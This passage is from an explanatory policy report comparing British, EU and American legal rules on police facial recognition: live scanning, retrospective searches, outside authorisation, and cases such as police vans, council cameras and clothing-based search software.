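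Others accept some use but want outside approval for it. In its response to the Home Office, the campaign group Liberty proposed that the act should list a few permitted purposes and require independent authorisation, following the EU's model. Liberty would also copy the EU's emergency rule, which lets the police start using the technology and request authorisation within 24 hours. The government's announcement does not mention approval by a judge or anyone else outside the police.

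PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), a submission from a group of academics, proposes making it an offence to use the technology without meeting the legal requirements. It follows the structure of the Investigatory Powers Act, which governs phone tapping. Criminal liability would give individual officers a reason to check that a deployment was lawful, whereas an injunction applies to the whole force and comes afterwards. But the risk of prosecution might also make officers too cautious to use the technology to search for a missing child, unless the law protected honest mistakes.

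Retrospective searches need their own rules. Gikay (2026), a legal academic at Brunel University, proposed that police searches of other bodies' databases should require higher levels of authorisation as the risk increases. A search of passport photographs, for example, covers tens of millions of people who have never had contact with the police. He also wants a single place for people to complain and seek redress.

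The two codes could produce odd results where police and private cameras film the same pavement. Page (2026) argued in *Two cameras, two rules* that the new law should extend to private bodies, since shops and police both scan people in public places. In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO insisted that data protection law must stay central. That law already covers both police and private operators, but in general terms.

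Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter in June setting out their "minimum, necessary" protections. As of 17 November, the bill had not yet come before Parliament. On 25 November, the Home Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs, announced an inquiry that will examine police technology more broadly, including concerns about bias in face recognition (*New inquiry*, 2026).

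### The EU's ban on live identification

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, starts from nearly the opposite position. Since February 2025 it has banned the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, unless an exception applies. "Remote" means the system identifies people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a moment before searching the footage.

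Police may use such a system only where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 types of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years

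Police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing it. A member state can also set narrower limits or keep the complete ban. Where the law allows the use, the police force must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Each use needs advance approval from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. The force may look only for specifically targeted people, within limits on time, place and the people concerned, and it must notify the national regulators afterwards.

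In an emergency, the police can start using the system without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete everything the system produced. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the software's output.

Much of what British forces do would fall outside the exceptions. In Croydon, 37 of the 173 arrests were for breaching court-imposed conditions, and both arrests at the first Peterborough operation were for failing to appear in court. Neither is on the list of serious crimes, though a few of those people may have been wanted for a crime that is. A judge would also have to decide whether checking faces against a watchlist of several thousand people counts as a search for specifically targeted individuals, which seems doubtful.

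Under EU restrictions, police will miss people whom British police would find with a facial recognition van. An EU force might be able to justify looking for someone like the woman arrested in Croydon after two decades at large, if her assault was serious enough, but it could hardly justify scanning a high street for six months in the hope that she would appear.

Nobody yet knows how firmly the EU will enforce the ban. Hungary's law on petty offences was an obvious test, and in July 2025 the European Commission was examining whether it complied. Ádám Remport of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union told Walker that none of the ban's exceptions could cover petty offences, let alone people exercising their right to assemble. Mario Di Carlo, a lawyer Walker also interviewed, considers the act "widely insufficient" for AI surveillance and regards the GDPR as the main protection. The act does not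 apply to systems used solely for national security, and its ban covers only law enforcement, so other rules govern use by shops and stadiums.

### Later searches in the EU

The police can search recorded footage much more freely. The AI Act treats software for this purpose as high-risk, so suppliers and users must meet safety and documentation duties. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, the police need approval from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours. They don't need approval for the first identification of a possible suspect if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the crime. For example, a detective with a clear picture of a robber leaving a bank could run the search without approval.

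The act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. That would rule out a search for everyone at a peaceful march, but not one for a person who threw a bottle there. Both searches might process the same faces and differ only in their stated reason.

In July 2026 the EU amended the act to postpone these duties for this kind of high-risk system until 2 December 2027. Until then, national law and the Law Enforcement Directive govern police use. The directive already allows the police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

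Live scanning leads to immediate confrontations, and officers have only a few minutes to notice a mistaken alert. These are better reasons than privacy for regulating it more strictly than later searches. The stricter treatment is hard to justify on privacy grounds alone, since a search of stored footage can reveal far more about a person than one live scan.

### American bans and state limits

In May 2019, San Francisco banned its departments, including the police, from using face recognition. Boston, Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon, passed similar bans over the next two years, and Portland extended its rules to private businesses that serve the public. Congress has considered several bills but has not passed a general law on police face recognition.

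A city's rules on face recognition can bind only its own staff, so state police and federal agents can still run searches there. A private network may also offer its results to the city's officers, as Project NOLA did in New Orleans. Boston's 2020 ordinance partly covers these cases. It bars the city from obtaining face recognition results or paying someone else to produce them, but officers may use evidence about a specific crime that came from such a system if nobody working for the city asked for it. Boston police could therefore probably use unsolicited tips like those Project NOLA sends.

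State laws tend to allow some use under set conditions. Under a 2020 Washington State law, a public agency generally needs a warrant to identify faces in real time or to use face recognition for continuing surveillance, except in an emergency. It can also get a court order to use the technology to find a missing person. Maine went further in 2021 and banned most government use, with an exception for investigating serious crimes. California banned face recognition on police body cameras from 2020, but the ban expired at the start of 2023.

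Lawsuits have also produced local rules. Robert Williams sued after Detroit police wrongly arrested him following a database search. In a 2024 settlement, the police agreed not to arrest people on a face match alone. Such a rule limits what officers do with a search result, but not how many people they search for.

Some cities now debate the cameras themselves. On 16 November 2026, San Diego's council decided to get rid of surveillance cameras (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*). Removing a camera prevents anyone from later switching on a new function, but the city also loses ordinary footage of robberies and road accidents.

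Where no statute applies, people must rely on the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that the police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's phone location records. In 2021 a federal appeals court applied that reasoning to Baltimore, where a police contractor photographed most of the city from planes during the day and the police kept the pictures for 45 days. The court found that the programme probably violated the Constitution because, although people appeared only as dots, officers could follow a dot to a home and identify the person.

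The Baltimore ruling is the closest American precedent for person re-identification, because it did not depend on a face, a name or any biometric data. But it binds courts in only five states, and it concerned a recording of almost a whole city. A single live face scan in a public street is much harder to challenge on the same grounds.

### Three cases under three sets of rules

The table shows how the British plan, the EU's rules and Boston's ordinances would apply to three systems: a police van that scans a shopping street, a council's always-on cameras with live face recognition, and software that lets the police match people in recorded video by their clothes. The British column is based on the November announcements and may change with the bill.

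| System | British plan | EU rules | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police van | Allowed if intelligence-led and proportionate | Banned, except for listed purposes with outside approval | Banned for city police |
| Council's always-on cameras | Covered for law enforcement and some safeguarding | Banned for law enforcement, with the same exceptions; other uses fall mainly under the GDPR | Banned |
| Clothing search | Covered if it counts as a "similar technology" | Data protection law applies; other duties depend on whether it is biometric | Outside the face ban, but the council must approve it |

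The main difference is who decides whether police can deploy a face recognition van. In London, a senior police officer would probably still approve the deployment, while a force in the EU would have to convince a judge or an independent authority. Boston's councillors ruled it out in all cases, so the city's police cannot use a van even to investigate a kidnapping. That is a real drawback, although the ban does not apply to state and federal police.

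Council cameras are the hardest case for the British plan. North Tyneside could argue that it uses its watchlists to detect crime and find vulnerable people, both of which the new act seems meant to cover. Preston's list of people banned from the town hall fits less well. If a ban for rudeness to staff is neither law enforcement nor safeguarding, the act might not apply, and the business code might not either, because a council is not a business. Parliament could close this gap by making the act cover public bodies' use of live face recognition for any purpose.

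The plan also makes the intelligence-led requirement a rule for the police. If it extended to councils, they would have trouble meeting it with an always-on camera, since nobody reviews the intelligence each morning before the camera starts to scan. A council might still claim that someone on its list could be nearby at any time. To prevent that, the law could require a new decision for each period of use, with a maximum number of hours.

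In the EU, the ban applies to the council if national law gives it police powers or if it runs the cameras on behalf of the police, and permanent scanning is then almost impossible to justify. If the council only wants to keep barred visitors out of a building, the ban does not apply, but it would need a basis in national law and a substantial public interest to process the faces of everyone who came in. Keeping out a few difficult visitors would be a weak argument for such an interest.

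None of these laws makes an exception for matching inside the camera. In Britain this follows from Bridges, and the EU defines identification by the comparison, whichever computer performs it. But where the matching happens affects enforcement. If a judge orders police to delete their results, they can clear one central server more easily than hundreds of cameras.

The clothing search shows the weakness of laws that target a specific technology. Boston's ban covers software that identifies people, or captures information about them, from the physical characteristics of the face, so it does not cover a tool that searches for a green coat and a black backpack. The city's separate 2021 surveillance technology ordinance at least requires the council to approve such a tool, so residents would have a chance to object before the police used it.

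EU law is less clear. The AI Act's explanatory text lists body shape, gait and posture as examples of features that can identify someone, but not clothing. The rules on biometric identification would probably cover software that recognises people by their walk and searches a database to establish who they are, but not software that matches only clothing. Even if the rules covered the tool, it would be subject to the duties for later searches, which start in December 2027, and not to the ban, because it searches recorded video.

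Britain can still avoid this problem. The government wants the law to cover "similar technologies", and the commissioner considers it essential that Parliament can add others later. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, proposes defining the technologies by function, so that the law would cover any tool the police use to identify, classify, match or monitor people. This definition would include the clothing search from the first day, whether or not clothing counts as biometric. It would also cover much harmless software, such as a program that counts the people on a platform by age group, so the act would need lighter duties for tools that cannot follow a person from one camera to the next.
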